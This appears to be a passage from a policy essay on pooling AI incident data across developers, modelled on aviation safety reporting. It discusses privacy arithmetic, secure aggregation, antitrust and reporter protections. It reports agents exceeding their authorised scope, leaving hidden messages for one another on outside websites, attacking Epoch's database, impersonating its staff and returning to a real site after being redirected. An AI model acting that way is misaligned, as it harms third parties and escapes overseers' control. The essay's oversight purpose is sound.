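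Something similar happened in July without a formal pool. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, other developers quickly found incidents they had missed. But if each company had only a 1% chance of noticing an incident each month, even four companies that shared everything would have waited about 25 months on average for the first warning. Poor detection probably caused more of the delay in 2026 than secrecy did.

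Telemetry might have revealed some of the breaches sooner. According to TechRadar, Anthropic's test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, although the models were told they were in an offline simulation. A daily count of outside connections from tests that should have been offline could have exposed this almost immediately. Anthropic could have made that count from its own data, but pooled data would also have shown that other companies had the same problem, which would have suggested a problem with how the industry sets up tests.

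The same count wouldn't have revealed the visa applications or the police tip, because those agents had a legitimate reason to be on the web. The developer would have had to compare what each agent submitted with what its task allowed.

All the events in the table happened during training or testing, so a pool limited to customers' sessions would have missed them. That is a strong reason to begin with test logs, which usually contain no customer data. Developers could start by pooling only the number of test runs meant to be offline and how many of them reached an outside address.

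Pooling would be most useful for patterns that nobody can recognise alone. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on ten other websites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site, according to ITPro, which cites Reuters and six independent investigators. Each site's owner could have dismissed the messages as spam, but someone with the logs of all ten sites could have noticed that they were connected. Website owners would therefore have to contribute their logs too, much as air traffic controllers' reports complement those of pilots.

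### Why three companies can't hide in an average

Airlines agreed to join ASIAS partly because it combines their data, which hides each airline's figures in a larger total. Few companies develop the most capable AI models, so combining their data would protect them much less.

Take three developers whose agents act outside their authorised scope in 5, 5 and 11 of every million sessions. The holder publishes only the average, m, which is 7. If the first two developers compare their own rates, a and b, they can work out the third's:

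c = 3m − a − b = 21 − 5 − 5 = 11.

In a pool of k developers, k − 1 would have to combine their figures to work out the remaining developer's rate from the average. That means five of the Forum's six members or, at least for national averages, 44 of the 45 airlines in ASIAS. Each company that publishes its own rate makes this easier. In a pool of three, if the second developer's rate is public, the first can work out the third's without help.

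Changes in membership can also reveal a company's rate. If a fourth developer joins and the average rises from 7 to 9 while the other rates stay the same, the newcomer's rate must be 4 × 9 − 3 × 7, or 15.

The holder could add random noise to the average before publishing it. With k companies, an error of e in the average becomes an error of k × e in the rate that rivals calculate for one of them. To blur that rate by about 5 per million, the noise would need to be about 5/3, or 1.7, with three companies, but only 5/45, or 0.1, with 45. An average of 7 give or take 0.1 is still precise, but with noise of 1.7, a rise from 7 to 9 could easily be an artefact. Adding fresh noise every month wouldn't solve the problem, because rivals could average it out if the true rates were stable.

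Secure aggregation is a technical method that solves a different problem. It lets the holder calculate a total without learning any company's figure. Each pair of companies agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. Say the first and second developers choose 70, the first and third choose 20, and the second and third choose 40. They then send:

- 5 + 70 + 20 = 95
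- 5 − 70 + 40 = −25
- 11 − 20 − 40 = −49

The random numbers cancel, so the total is 21 and the average is 7. Real systems use much larger numbers, so that each message looks random. This method would be valuable if the companies didn't trust the holder. But two of them could still work out the third's rate by subtracting their own from the total, and the holder couldn't check whether the third had used the wrong definition.

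It might be better for the holder to publish less, announcing only that a rate had at least doubled at two or more companies. A company whose own rate had not changed would then know that both of its rivals had a problem, but not how bad it was.

Companies may also care less about this than airlines do, because they already publish some failures under their own names. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. However, a company that chooses what to publish can leave out an embarrassing rate, which would break the agreement if it had joined a pool.

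### Customers, competitors and courts

Customer confidentiality is a serious obstacle to pooling ordinary sessions. OpenAI excluded business accounts from its own study of ChatGPT's misbehaviour, and giving those conversations to an outside body would be even harder to justify than studying them internally. But the outside body doesn't need the conversations to calculate a rate. Each developer could run an agreed query on its own servers and send back only the counts, as airlines did in the early years of ASIAS.

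Developers can't query data they haven't kept, and some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing. Software could count events during each session and save only the totals, but then nobody could recount old sessions using a better definition of an event. Airlines have the same problem after they delete flight data. GovAI wants regulators to specify what developers must preserve.

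The organisations that agents break into need to keep logs too. TechRadar reports an 84-day delay before Australia was notified, so an organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days would have no logs of a similar breach left to check by the time it heard about it. But keeping everything makes the logs harder to review. OpenAI's retrospective review covered 50 petabytes of data, and the company relied on AI to choose what people should examine. Anthropic's similar search missed the January incident.

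Antitrust law could also deter the companies from pooling data, because regulators worry when competitors exchange it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a narrow waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He suspects they want to keep out smaller rivals.

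Ferguson's concern is reasonable for an agreement about how fast to release models, but weaker for a count of safety events. The session totals needed to calculate rates are more sensitive because they show how much business a company has. An independent holder could keep those totals secret and publish rates only after a delay. It could also admit smaller developers on the same terms, which would answer part of Ferguson's objection and make it harder to work out any one company's figures from the averages. Developers would probably still want written assurance from the regulators before sharing data.

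Sharing detailed records puts trade secrets and security at greater risk than sharing counts. SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone* argues that companies should save everything an agent saw and did, including web pages that might later change, so that others can test whether they have the same weakness. Other developers would learn much more from these records than from a rate. But records of successful break-ins would be very useful to an attacker, and they could reveal how each company monitors its agents. The sensible compromise is to pool counts widely and share full records only with the few people who need them to fix a particular problem.

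Developers also fear that their reports will become evidence against them. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed legal protection for companies that take part in a reporting scheme, and GovAI now recommends trying this. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) also wants clearer protections. Aviation's experience supports such protections, but in aviation they cover the report and not the underlying facts, and AI developers should get no more than that. For example, a company whose agent has broken into a hospital's computer systems shouldn't escape a lawsuit by reporting the break-in first.

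### Who would play the union's part?

Pilot unions made ASAP and FOQA possible by bargaining on behalf of pilots, who could explain what had happened. An AI agent has no licence to lose and doesn't file protected reports. A developer can ask an agent why it did something, but a TechRadar article advises treating the agent's answer as a claim and looking for independent evidence.

Engineers know much of the context that logs don't record. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, which tests AI agents, gave some of them an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the website of the research organisation Epoch AI for answers that didn't exist, tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they twice returned to the real one. Neely (2026) describes Trajectory's published account of the incident in *Incident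 reports as the practical AI regulator*. The account mentions a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave, which no log of the agents' actions would have shown.

An engineer who set up a test badly has the same reason to keep quiet as a pilot who dialled the wrong altitude. A program like ASAP could protect her if she reported the mistake promptly and had not been reckless. Its committee could include her employer, an elected staff representative and an outside safety body. Few AI engineers have a union to negotiate such a program, but they could report directly to a neutral organisation, as flight crews do to NASA. Contractors would need the same protection, since developers often hire other firms to run their tests.

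Users know what they asked an agent to do and whether they wanted the result. They usually have more to fear from exposure than from punishment, so they would need someone to protect their privacy. A gatekeeper who worked for neither the developer nor the data holder could contact a user about a suspicious session and pass on the explanation without the user's name. A trade association could negotiate the terms for business customers.

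Organisations being tested should also have a say. Epoch, the target of Trajectory's test, published its own account on the same day as Trajectory, so readers could compare what each had observed. Epoch also called for evaluators to get consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterwards. No law required either organisation to publish. Neely thinks both stayed honest because each was certain the other would publish, though he concedes that two reports are weak evidence for a general rule.

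### Who could act on the findings

A developer can retrain its own model, but an industry-wide problem needs someone who can bring the companies together. The accord's regular meetings might grow into something like the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, although the accord does not provide any data for those meetings.

The US government is also building a reporting channel. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. An urgent channel to the government is useful when an agent is inside someone's network. Developers are less likely to use it to report minor problems candidly, because they may expect officials to use the reports for enforcement.

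The demand for immediate reports also conflicts with the demand for accurate ones. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that some governments want a deep analysis first while others want to be told at once. European aviation resolved this conflict by setting separate deadlines for the first report and the analysis. It seems governments could do the same for AI.

On October 28 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot with common incident categories and secure sharing, citing aviation's study of near misses as the model. Singapore had earlier joined a group of countries whose statement called for shared reporting of serious incidents, but neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*. In November seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft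 and OpenAI, backed better incident reporting in a declaration announced by the French presidency. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

These proposals are closer to ASAP than to ASIAS, because they would collect reports of things that somebody noticed. That isn't a reason to oppose them, since crew reporting had been running for years when ASIAS began, and a shared set of categories would be useful for telemetry too. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) had already recommended combining several kinds of reporting, drawing on other industries' experience.

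Matias and Zhang raise the harder problem that even a perfect pool of the largest developers' logs would leave out models that people run on their own computers. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models of this kind could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. No developer would have logs of the worm's model use, so the first evidence would have to come from the people whose machines it had attacked.
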